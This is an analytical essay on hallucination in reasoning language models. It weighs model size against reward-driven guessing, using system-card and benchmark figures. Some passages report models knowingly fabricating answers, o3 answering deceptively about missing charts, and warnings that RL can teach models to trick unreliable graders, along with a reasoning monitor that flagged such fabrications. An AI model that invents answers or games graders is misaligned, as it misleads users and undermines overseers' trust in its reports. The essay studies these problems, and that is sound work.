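Li and Ng conclude that the variance is extremely high when p is small. Their formula contradicts this, since for a given v the variance shrinks as p falls. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. The proof supports only the weaker claim that the standard deviation grows relative to the size of the mean. Their ratio is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01. This means that on hard problems the model gets no signal most of the time and an occasional large one, which could well make learning slow and erratic. But noise of this kind doesn't push a model toward false answers over abstentions.

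The second theorem is about entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. A model that rarely succeeds must keep trying unlikely outputs to find one that earns a reward. Li and Ng argue that maximizing the reward therefore requires entropy to stay above some minimum, and that the extra variety makes hallucination more likely.

The argument shows that a model needs variety to learn, but it doesn't show that the reward preserves that variety. A model that gives the same correct answer every time earns the highest possible reward with zero entropy. A model with high entropy could also assign some of its probability to different ways of saying "I don't know".

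According to the third theorem, a model can get stuck on a wrong answer. If it always gives that answer, every sample earns 0 and the gradient is zero, so training doesn't correct it. This is correct, and the same thing happens in a GRPO group with no right answers. It explains how a confident error could survive training, but not where the error came from, because the reward never directly reinforces a wrong answer. A model that always abstains would get stuck in the same way, since it also earns 0 every time.

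Li and Ng's main experiments measure accuracy, response length and the factuality of the reasoning, but not gradient variance or entropy, so they do not show whether either of those causes hallucination. The simple comparison between guessing and abstaining is the better explanation, because it at least predicts which of the two a model will learn to do.

### Thinking as a way to notice ignorance

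Reasoning could also make hallucination rarer, as OpenAI suggested in 2024 when its first reasoning models declined more SimpleQA questions than their non-reasoning counterparts. A model that reasons before it answers can propose a birth date, try to recall supporting facts, and start again. If it produces a different date each time, it has good evidence that its answers are unreliable.

OpenAI tried a similar external check in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Four reasoning models from different companies answered each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then compared its two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to 14%, and its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. The other three models also made fewer errors and got fewer questions right.

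Disagreement between attempts is therefore a useful sign that a model doesn't know the answer, and a long chain of thought could reveal it. But acting on that sign lowered these models' accuracy by between 3 and 13 points, so a reward for accuracy alone would train a model to ignore it. A model may correctly estimate that it has only a 10% chance of being right and still score better by guessing. For this reason, OpenAI's 2025 paper warns that reasoning is not a complete remedy. Reasoning helps most with answers that a model can work out, such as letter counts, rather than facts it must recall, such as birthdays. DeepSeek-R1 reliably counts the letters in a word, where the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 often failed.

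Damani and colleagues prompted their HotpotQA model, trained with the standard reward, to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Its calibration error on the unrelated questions fell from 0.46 to 0.39, roughly the level before training. In earlier research they cite, Yoon and colleagues found that slow thinking can improve calibration, while Mei and colleagues found that deeper reasoning can make models more overconfident, although introspection sometimes helped.

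OpenAI reported in September 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, "especially when reasoning". This would be expected if thinking helps a model detect gaps in its knowledge and training gives some reward for acknowledging them, but also if thinking simply helps the model recall more facts.

### Whether a small model can know its limits

In the same article, OpenAI rejects the idea that only large models can avoid hallucination, and says a small model may more easily recognize what it can't answer. Its example is a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can simply answer "I don't know" to a Māori question. But this example covers only total ignorance, and even a small model has partial knowledge of many subjects.

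OpenAI adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. A weather forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days can predict a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated. Similarly, a model that gets 24% of SimpleQA questions right would be calibrated if it claimed 24% confidence in every answer.

Calibration of this kind is easy to achieve, but it doesn't help a model choose which questions to decline. With a threshold of 0.75, the model would decline every question, including the quarter it could have answered correctly. To abstain well, it has to tell the questions it can answer from those it can't. Wei and colleagues' calibration results suggest that small models may be worse at this.

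GPT-5 mini can evidently distinguish, to some extent, the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Without the instruction to guess, it declined most of the questions that were beyond it. It was right on 43% of the questions it did answer, compared with about 9% of the extra ones it answered under the instruction. It was still far from reliable, because more than half of its answers were wrong even without the instruction.

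The reward also affects how much a model's size changes its error rate. If a model always guesses, almost every fact it lacks becomes a wrong answer. The SimpleQA accuracy gap between o3 (0.49) and o4-mini (0.20) would then add 29 percentage points of error. At GPT-5 mini's guessing rate of 25%, the same gap would add only about 7 points.

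## OpenAI's published figures for small and large models

In December 2024 OpenAI published a system card for o1 that covers two sizes of model, with and without reasoning training. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini answer straight away, while o1 and the smaller o1-mini write out a chain of thought first. OpenAI gave the shares of right and wrong answers, from which the last two columns below are calculated. They show the share of questions the model declined and its guessing rate, which is the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining.

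| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| PersonQA | o1 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| PersonQA | GPT-4o-mini | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| PersonQA | o1-mini | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
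| SimpleQA | o1-mini | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

At both sizes and on both tests, the reasoning model gave fewer wrong answers and had a lower guessing rate. If reasoning training always taught models to guess, the guessing rate should have gone up.

o1 improved partly by getting more questions right. o1-mini got slightly fewer right than GPT-4o-mini, so its whole improvement came from declining. Per 100 PersonQA questions, it gave 25 fewer wrong answers and 8 fewer right ones. On SimpleQA it gave 30 fewer wrong answers and only 2 fewer right ones, which is a much better trade.

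Size also mattered, but its effect on wrong answers depended on the guessing rate. From GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini, PersonQA accuracy fell by 22 points and wrong answers rose by 22. From o1 to o1-mini, accuracy fell by 35 points but wrong answers rose by only 7, because o1-mini declined most of the questions it couldn't answer.

### Why the first reasoning models declined more

One of OpenAI's SimpleQA experiments gives some support to its 2024 suggestion that these models use their reasoning to notice what they don't know. OpenAI asked four models each question 100 times and compared how often a model gave an answer with how often that answer was right. The two frequencies matched most closely for o1-preview, an early release of o1, where they were roughly equal. The consistency of its answers was therefore a good sign of whether it knew something, but the experiment doesn't show that the model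 uses this signal within a single chain of thought.

A model can also answer despite signs in its reasoning that it lacks the information. For the o1 system card, OpenAI used GPT-4o to check about 100,000 of o1-preview's responses to synthetic prompts, and the reasoning behind them, for deception. It flagged 43 responses in which the model had made something up and its reasoning contained evidence that it was aware of doing so. Most of these were answers to requests for references that the model couldn't look up. The flagged responses were only 0.04% of the total, but most prompts probably didn't ask for obscure facts, and the method can detect only what appears in the written reasoning.

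OpenAI may also have trained its o1 models specifically to decline to answer. It said that reasoning helps them follow its guidelines, but didn't disclose whether any of these guidelines concern uncertain facts. It also didn't disclose whether o1 and GPT-4o started from the same base model, or whether o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini did, so the December figures aren't a before-and-after comparison. They show that a reasoning model need not guess more than an ordinary one, but they can't show that reasoning training reduced guessing.

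### From o3-mini to o4-mini

OpenAI released another small reasoning model, o3-mini, in January 2025. In its system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini answered 21.7% of PersonQA questions correctly and 14.8% wrongly. In the April card, o4-mini answered far more questions correctly (36%) but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers (48%). o3-mini declined more than 63% of the questions, and its guessing rate was only 0.19. Had it guessed as often as o4-mini, it would have answered about 59% of the questions wrongly.

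OpenAI used reinforcement learning for both models, so reinforcement learning as such cannot explain why o4-mini gave more wrong answers, and neither can a shortage of facts. Something else must differ between them, and a similar difference appears among the larger models. In the April card, the guessing rate on PersonQA rose by about 0.50 from o1 (0.30) to o3 (0.80), and by 0.56 from o3-mini to o4-mini. These similar rises at both sizes suggest that OpenAI changed how it trained that generation of models, and make it less likely that o4-mini guesses because it is small.

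OpenAI hasn't identified the change. o3 and o4-mini had a new ability to use tools, including a web browser, while reasoning. This fits OpenAI's later suggestion that its models do badly without a browser because it trained them to rely on one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that models may learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident or to trick an unreliable grader, even when their own reasoning indicates uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. This is closer to the guessing explanation, but OpenAI described it as a general risk, not as a diagnosis of o3.

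The same card shows o3's readiness to answer especially clearly in a test where OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. OpenAI's grader classed o3's responses as deceptive 87% of the time, compared with 9% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking. Limited storage for facts can't explain the difference, because no model could have known what was in a missing chart. OpenAI gave no result for o4-mini.

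OpenAI also measured errors in longer answers, which are closer to what people ask chatbots for. It gave models without browsing prompts from FActScore, a benchmark that asks for biographies of notable people, and used o3 with a browser to check each factual claim. According to OpenAI's chart, about 24% of o3's claims and 38% of o4-mini's were wrong, compared with less than 7% for GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, which have no reasoning training.

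As on PersonQA, o4-mini did worse than o3 on facts about people. But in answers about general concepts, 2.3% of o4-mini's claims were wrong, against 5.9% of o3's. A lower error rate per claim can come from more knowledge or from leaving out uncertain claims, so this measure can't separate knowledge from guessing.

### Small models in the GPT-5 family

In August 2025 OpenAI tested a new set of reasoning models on SimpleQA without web access. gpt-5-thinking replaced o3, gpt-5-thinking-mini replaced o4-mini, and gpt-5-thinking-nano was even smaller.

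| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| o3 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

The difference in wrong answers between gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini comes almost entirely from guessing. Both small GPT-5 reasoning models also gave fewer wrong answers than the large one. When OpenAI explained o4-mini's results, it said to expect the opposite from small models.

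The size explanation fits gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano better. From mini to nano, accuracy halved, the guessing rate hardly changed, and wrong answers rose from 26% to 31%. This is what should happen if the smaller model knows fewer facts but guesses at the same rate. The rise was modest because both models declined to answer about two-thirds of the questions they didn't get right.

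The larger GPT-5 models guessed at similar rates with and without reasoning (0.89 for gpt-5-thinking and 0.87 for gpt-5-main), so the small reasoning models are the unusual ones in this family.

OpenAI said that one aim of GPT-5's training was to reduce hallucination when the models rely on their own knowledge. It described one relevant method, in which it gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as coding without the necessary access or answering a question about a missing image, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI didn't disclose whether it used a similar reward for factual questions, or whether the smaller models had the same training. If it did reward such admissions on factual questions, it is odd that the large model still guessed so often on SimpleQA.

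### The closest comparison of size alone

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for gpt-oss-120b and 20.9 billion for gpt-oss-20b, two reasoning models that anyone can download. OpenAI described the same post-training for both, using reinforcement learning techniques similar to those for o3. It tested both without browsing.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
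|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-120b | 0.298 | 0.491 | 0.211 | 0.70 |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-20b | 0.155 | 0.532 | 0.313 | 0.63 |
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-120b | 0.168 | 0.782 | 0.050 | 0.94 |
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-20b | 0.067 | 0.914 | 0.019 | 0.98 |

On PersonQA, the smaller model was right about half as often as the larger one, and its share of wrong answers was 4 points higher. If it had guessed at the larger model's rate of 0.70, the increase would have been 10 points, but it declined to answer more often and so avoided about 6 points of wrong answers. On SimpleQA, its guessing rate was slightly higher than the larger model's, and its share of wrong answers was 13 points higher.

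The smaller model knew much less on both tests, as the size explanation predicts, but it guessed less often on one and more often on the other. These results give no sign that shrinking a model generally makes it guess more. They also show that size affects recall more than reasoning. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the two models scored 92.5% and 91.7% at their highest reasoning setting without tools.

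The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models' training also differed. OpenAI used almost ten times fewer GPU-hours to train gpt-oss-20b than the larger model. Both models use only some of their parameters for each token, 5.1 billion in the larger and 3.6 billion in the smaller, so the smaller should need only about 1.4 times less computation per token. If GPU-hours are roughly proportional to this computation, gpt-oss-20b was trained on about a seventh as much text. Since models learn facts better when those facts appear more often in training, some of its lower accuracy may come from having less training text.

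The gpt-oss results also suggest that the lack of a browser doesn't fully explain the hallucinations. OpenAI trained these models to work with or without tools, depending on their instructions, yet when they couldn't answer a SimpleQA question correctly, they nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

### Splitting o4-mini's gap

In the April 2025 system card, o4-mini's wrong-answer rate on PersonQA was 15 percentage points higher than o3's and 32 points higher than o1's. The wrong-answer rate is (1 − C) × g, where C is accuracy and g is the guessing rate, so each gap can come from a difference in either or both.

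o1 failed to get 53% of the questions right and guessed on 30% of those, which gives its wrong-answer rate of 16%. If its accuracy fell to o4-mini's level and its guessing rate stayed the same, it would miss 64% of the questions and give wrong answers to about 19% (0.64 × 0.30), a rise of 3 points. Raising its guessing rate to o4-mini's 75% would add the other 29 points of the gap between the two models.

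Raising the guessing rate first changes the split. The share of wrong answers rises 24 points, to about 40% (0.53 × 0.75), and lowering accuracy then adds 8. Depending on the order, guessing accounts for 24 to 29 of the 32 points and knowledge for 3 to 8.

The order matters because the wrong-answer rate is the share of questions the model misses multiplied by its guessing rate on those questions. Here the share missed rises by 0.11 and the guessing rate by about 0.45, and multiplying the two increases gives about 5 points of extra errors. These errors occur only when both rates rise, so assigning them to one cause is arbitrary.

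The comparison with o3 gives a different result. o3 had a guessing rate of 0.80, slightly above o4-mini's 0.75, and answered far more questions correctly. Going from o3 to o4-mini, changing accuracy first adds 19 points to the hallucination rate, and changing the guessing rate then removes 4. In the other order, the guessing rate removes 2 points and accuracy adds 17. Either way, o4-mini's lower accuracy accounts for more than the whole gap. The small difference in guessing rates isn't strong evidence that o4-mini was more cautious than o3, since OpenAI published figures to only two decimal places and hasn't disclosed the number of questions.

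The estimated share of o4-mini's hallucination that comes from missing knowledge depends on which model is used for comparison. o3 is the better baseline for the effect of size, because OpenAI released it with o4-mini and described their training together. o1 is also larger than o4-mini, judging by the names, but it is from an earlier generation, so comparing the two mixes the effect of size with that of whatever changed in training.

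The SimpleQA results support the size explanation more strongly. o4-mini's rate of wrong answers was 28 percentage points higher than o3's, and its lower accuracy accounts for the whole difference. Its rate was 35 points higher than o1's, with less knowledge explaining 22 to 27 of those points and more guessing explaining 8 to 13. Guessing explains less here because o1 already guessed, rather than declining to answer, on 83% of the questions it didn't get right.

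GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning training, shows how different two models with the same wrong-answer rate can be. In its system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that it got 78% of PersonQA questions right and 19% wrong, while o1 got 55% right and 20% wrong. GPT-4.5 guessed on 86% of the questions it missed, about twice o1's rate of 44%. It gave few wrong answers because it missed few questions, and o1 because it declined many. (The card also lists GPT-4o at 0.28 right and 0.52 wrong. These are GPT-4o-mini's figures in the o1 card, so OpenAI probably mislabelled the column.)

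### Conflicting figures for o4-mini and o1

In the gpt-oss card, OpenAI also published a new PersonQA result for o4-mini. Its accuracy was 0.356, practically the same as in April, but its wrong-answer rate was 0.361, down from 0.48. It declined 28% of the questions, up from 16%, and its guessing rate fell from 0.75 to 0.56. OpenAI didn't explain the difference.

o1's results have changed too. OpenAI reported 0.55 right and 0.20 wrong in December 2024, but by April 2025 the figures were 0.47 and 0.16. The table repeats the calculation for each combination, in percentage points.

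| o4-mini figures | Compared with | Gap | Knowledge changed first | Guessing changed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 15 | knowledge 19, guessing −4 | knowledge 17, guessing −2 |
| August 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 3 | knowledge 19, guessing −16 | knowledge 13, guessing −10 |
| April 2025 | o1, April 2025 | 32 | knowledge 3, guessing 29 | knowledge 8, guessing 24 |
| August 2025 | o1, April 2025 | 20 | knowledge 3, guessing 17 | knowledge 6, guessing 14 |
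| April 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 28 | knowledge 8, guessing 20 | knowledge 14, guessing 14 |
| August 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 16 | knowledge 9, guessing 7 | knowledge 11, guessing 5 |

With the August figure, o4-mini's rate of wrong answers is still higher than o3's, but only by 3 points, because o4-mini guesses less often.

The comparison with o1 is less secure because it depends on which system cards the results come from. With o1's April results, guessing accounts for more of o4-mini's gap with o1 than knowledge does, whichever o4-mini results are used. With o1's December results, the two parts can be equal if o4-mini's April results are used, and knowledge is the larger part if its August results are used. The April results are the fairest to compare because OpenAI published them side by side. They support the claim that the gap is mostly guessing, but the claim needs better evidence.

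OpenAI could have updated the models between tests. In several system cards, including the one for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI warned that comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models and may differ from those published at launch. An update that made o4-mini decline to answer more often, without changing its knowledge, would produce the August result.

OpenAI could also have changed the test. Between the earlier cards and the GPT-5 card, SimpleQA accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.54 for o3, from 0.20 to 0.24 for o4-mini and from 0.38 to 0.44 for GPT-4o. With 4,326 questions, the margin of error on each score is at most about 1.5 percentage points, so these rises are unlikely to be due to chance. A new prompt or grader would explain similar rises in three models more easily than three separate updates would. There is no similar evidence on whether the PersonQA test changed.

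OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns readers that they generally shouldn't compare safety test scores across system cards, because graders, datasets and other details change over time.

### What the cards leave out

Apart from the gpt-oss pair, OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of any model in these comparisons, so outsiders can't use the figures to work out how much accuracy falls for a given reduction in size.

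The base models may differ in other ways. The software developer Simon Willison noted that GPT-5's training data ends in late September 2024, while the data for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano ends in late May. The four extra months of text probably matter little for SimpleQA, because the answers to its questions don't change. But the different dates suggest that OpenAI didn't simply train the same model at three sizes on the same data.

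The missing detail about rewards is more serious. OpenAI used reinforcement learning for o3-mini, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but the three models guessed at very different rates. Without knowing what OpenAI rewarded in each model's training, outsiders can't tell whether o4-mini learned to guess from rewards for correct answers, from training with a browser or from something else. They also can't run PersonQA on models whose training they do know, because the test is private.

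Later cards have been less useful for this question. The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) include no SimpleQA or PersonQA results and no mini model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models at different prices: the flagship, Sol, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI tested these models for hallucination on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It counted how often each new model made any error and how often the model repeated the reported one.

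In recent tests on conversations from real use, OpenAI found that larger models still tended to be more factual. But OpenAI counted errors and did not separately report how often each model declined to answer, so we can't tell from this result whether the smaller models know less or guess more.

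## Independent tests of current models

OpenAI produced its figures by testing its own models. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gives models from many developers the same test of factual recall. Its 6,000 questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded ambiguous ones, and the team tried them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard. To answer one question, a model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

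Models answer without tools, with instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. OpenAI used the opposite instruction to make GPT-5 mini guess, so a model that guesses here does so despite the prompt. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The coke figure is 24.8, so an answer of "25" is partially correct. When Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times, the scores barely changed. They warn that questions written by GPT-5 may favor OpenAI's models.

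### The guessing rate under another name

Jackson and colleagues define a model's hallucination rate as

incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

This measure is the same as the guessing rate, except that the responses counted as neither right nor wrong include partially correct answers as well as abstentions. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81% by this measure, which is a share of the 61% it did not get right. OpenAI's measure is a share of all questions, so it would give about 49% for the same answers (0.61 × 0.81).

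The test's headline score, the Omniscience Index, is 100 × (C − W). A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, which puts the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being right, although the prompt doesn't mention it. Declining every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth of the 36 models in the paper. Because W = (1 − C) × g, anyone with the index and the guessing rate can work out the accuracy:

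C = (index/100 + g) / (1 + g)

This helps because Artificial Analysis often publishes only two of the three.

### Size within a model family

Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, Jackson and colleagues found a clear positive association between size and accuracy. They found no consistent association between size and guessing, and several small models, including Nvidia's 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano, scored better on the index than models of similar or larger size. They give no correlation coefficient for either measure. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) still described the link between accuracy and size as strong.

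Comparing models from one developer removes some of the other differences. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Total parameters | Right | Guessing rate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 43% | 94% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 37% | 96% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 14.7% | 82% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | 12.8% | 80% | 70% |
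| Claude 4.1 Opus | undisclosed | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | undisclosed | 16% | 26% | 22% |

The DeepSeek guessing rates are from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026), and the accuracies are calculated from the index scores there, −10 for Pro and −23 for Flash. This pair fits the size explanation well, because the smaller model's wrong answers made up 7 percentage points more of all questions, and its lower accuracy accounts for about 6 of those points.

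The two small models from Alibaba's Qwen series in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) fit this pattern less well. The larger one, with 9B parameters, got slightly more right but also guessed slightly more, so the two gave wrong answers equally often. The 2-point difference in guessing is barely larger than sampling error, but there is no sign that the smaller model guesses more.

Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, but Haiku is the small, cheap model in its range. It answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as Opus but gave fewer wrong answers, because it declined so many. At Opus' guessing rate, it would have been wrong on about 40% of the questions instead of 22%. Opus 4.1 is from an earlier generation, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the test, also gives a guessing rate of 48% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the larger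 model from Haiku's generation. OpenAI's small GPT-5 reasoning models similarly gave fewer wrong answers than the large one on SimpleQA.

Some developers have also improved a model without changing its size, which allows a comparison with size held constant. In July 2026 DeepSeek updated V4 Flash, keeping the architecture and the 284 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the new version scored 10 points higher on its Intelligence Index, a broad average of tests of reasoning, coding and other skills. The model's accuracy on factual questions stayed at 37%, while its guessing rate fell from 96% to 84%.

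The other two cases are similar. Qwen3.5 4B scored 9 points higher on the Intelligence Index than its predecessor of the same size, while its accuracy went from 12.7% to 12.8% and its guessing rate from 84% to 80%. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters, the same as GLM-5.1. It scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.1 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Its accuracy rose from 24.2% to 25.1%, and its guessing rate fell from 29.4% to 28.1%.

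Three models became much more capable without growing, but none gained a full point of factual accuracy. This is good evidence that size limits recall in deployed models, at least within a developer's own line. All three also guessed a little less, which counts against a simple version of the reasoning explanation, in which making a model better at reasoning makes it guess more. But Artificial Analysis had by then been ranking models on guessing for months, so their developers may have worked on it separately.

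### How much large models differ

The guessing rate varies enormously among large models. These are the latest results on the original 6,000 questions.

| Model | Right | Guessing rate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43% | 94% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25% | 28% | 21% |

GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 gave almost the same share of wrong answers, but Fable 5's share of correct answers was 40 percentage points higher. The amount of reasoning doesn't explain the gap between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro either. Across the Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 wrote about 43,000 tokens per task, most of them reasoning, and V4 Pro wrote about 37,000.

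The rows for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 should be read with caution. Artificial Analysis published the 57% accuracy for GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting. The 86% comes from *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post by Oliver Shrimpton on arrowtsx.dev that quotes Artificial Analysis' chart without naming the setting. The post also gives 48% for Fable 5 in June, while Artificial Analysis (2026) put it at 63.6% in September.

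A safety mechanism may explain part of that difference. In June, Anthropic's system passed some of Fable 5's questions to Claude Opus 4.8, which guessed on only 36% of the questions it missed. But to lower the rate from 63.6% to 48% by itself, this fallback would have had to handle more than half the questions Fable 5 missed, which seems too many. Artificial Analysis recorded the fallback in about 8% of tasks overall, though those tasks were concentrated in scientific and factual tests.

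Anthropic's newer models have tended to guess more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the guessing rate rose 14 percentage points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, to 50%. Fable 5.1 guessed 9 points more often than Fable 5 but also got more right, and the two effects cancelled out in its index score.

Google's models, by contrast, came to guess less often. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives Gemini 3 Pro an index of 13 in November 2025 and an accuracy of 53%, 14 points above Grok 4's, which imply a guessing rate of about 85%. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon had a guessing rate of 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%, the two lowest in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the live results for a new version of the test.

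The two versions aren't strictly comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, including some new ones, leaves out questions that had become too easy, and uses a different grading model. A change of questions could plausibly move the guessing rate by a few points, but it is very unlikely to move it by 70.

The Gemini 4 result also bears on how many right answers must be withheld to stop a model guessing. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that most gains in factual accuracy have come from expanding models' knowledge rather than improving their ability to recognize its limits. They suspect that models can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to abstain without losing many right answers. In their simulation, cutting errors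 from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers, a loss they think developers are often unwilling to accept.

Gemini 4 Carbon seems to have lost a much smaller share of its right answers in avoiding wrong ones. Its index of 54 and guessing rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the same version, got 68% right and about 22% wrong. If Carbon could have answered roughly as many questions correctly as Fable, which nobody has tested, it avoided wrong answers on about 17% of the questions and lost right answers on about 9%. That loss would be about an eighth, rather than half, of the right answers it could have given.

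### Switching thinking off

Many reasoning models have a setting for how long they reason before answering, and some can skip the chain of thought. Artificial Analysis lists these settings separately, which looks like a convenient way to measure how reasoning affects hallucination.

Published results for the same model at different reasoning settings don't reveal much. GPT-5 at its "minimal" setting was among the ten most accurate models in the original paper, and Jackson and colleagues singled it out for guessing too often. At the high setting, GPT-5 also guessed on 81% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, so it guessed readily with and without much thinking. At the highest settings, extra thinking adds little recall. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 57% at "xhigh" and 56% at "high", and Fable 5.1's was 68% at its maximum setting and 67% one step below.

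In contrast to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a guessing rate of 25% with thinking off, according to Artificial Analysis. The same results page listed Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus at 0% with thinking on. These zeros are much more likely to be missing results than real rates, because the paper reports 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

Even complete and reliable pairs of results with thinking on and off wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. DeepSeek V4 and Qwen3.5 use the same parameters in both modes, and reasoning training has already changed those parameters. Switching thinking off removes the chain of thought but doesn't undo that training.

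Suppose reasoning training raised the share of missed questions on which a model guessed from 50% to 90%, whether or not the model wrote out its thoughts. Comparing the model with thinking on and off would show no difference, and so would miss the effect of the training. The comparison can also show a difference that reasoning didn't cause. A developer may train the non-thinking mode on separate examples of short, direct answers, and if those examples encourage guessing, the model will guess more with thinking off.

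The on/off comparison therefore tests only whether writing out a chain of thought changes how this trained model answers. Measuring the effect of reasoning training requires a copy of the model from before that training, which a leaderboard of finished products doesn't normally include.

### What else differs between deployed models

Shrimpton concludes that very large models failed to learn to say "I don't know" because of their size, based on a comparison of GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about twice as large and guesses more than three times as often. Two smaller models undermine this conclusion. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is less than half the size of GLM-5.2, guessed on 96% of the questions it missed, and Qwen3.5 4B guessed on 80%. With so few models and such large differences between developers, the conclusion depends on which two models are compared.

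Those differences include the training text, the rewards, and whatever the developer taught the model about expressing uncertainty. Developers disclose little about these and tend to change them all at once between models, so even the three same-size upgrades can't show which change lowered the guessing rate.

Size is hard to define for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion. GLM-5.2 is much larger by either count, yet its accuracy is 12 points lower. Some of that gap could be because GLM-5.2 attempted only 47% of the questions and may have declined some it could have answered correctly. But to match V4 Flash, it would have to answer correctly about 23% of the questions it declined, and only about 9% of GPT-5 mini's extra guesses on SimpleQA were correct. GLM-5.2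 has probably learned fewer of the facts this test covers, perhaps because its training text included fewer of them.

The biggest problem in testing the reasoning explanation is that nearly every leading model now goes through reasoning training, which leaves few models to compare against. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is one of the few large models in the original paper that predate reasoning training, and its guessing rate of 51% was among the lowest at the time. That is weak evidence that reasoning training raises guessing, because GLM-5.2 has had reasoning training and has a guessing rate of 28%, and Llama 3.1 also differs from today's models in age, training text and developer.

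## The same base model with and without reasoning training

For some open-weight models, the versions from before and after reasoning training are both publicly available. DeepSeek, for example, trained several models from Meta and Alibaba to imitate the reasoning of its DeepSeek-R1. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses releases like these to compare twelve reasoning models with counterparts that answer directly.

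### Twelve pairs and three training routes

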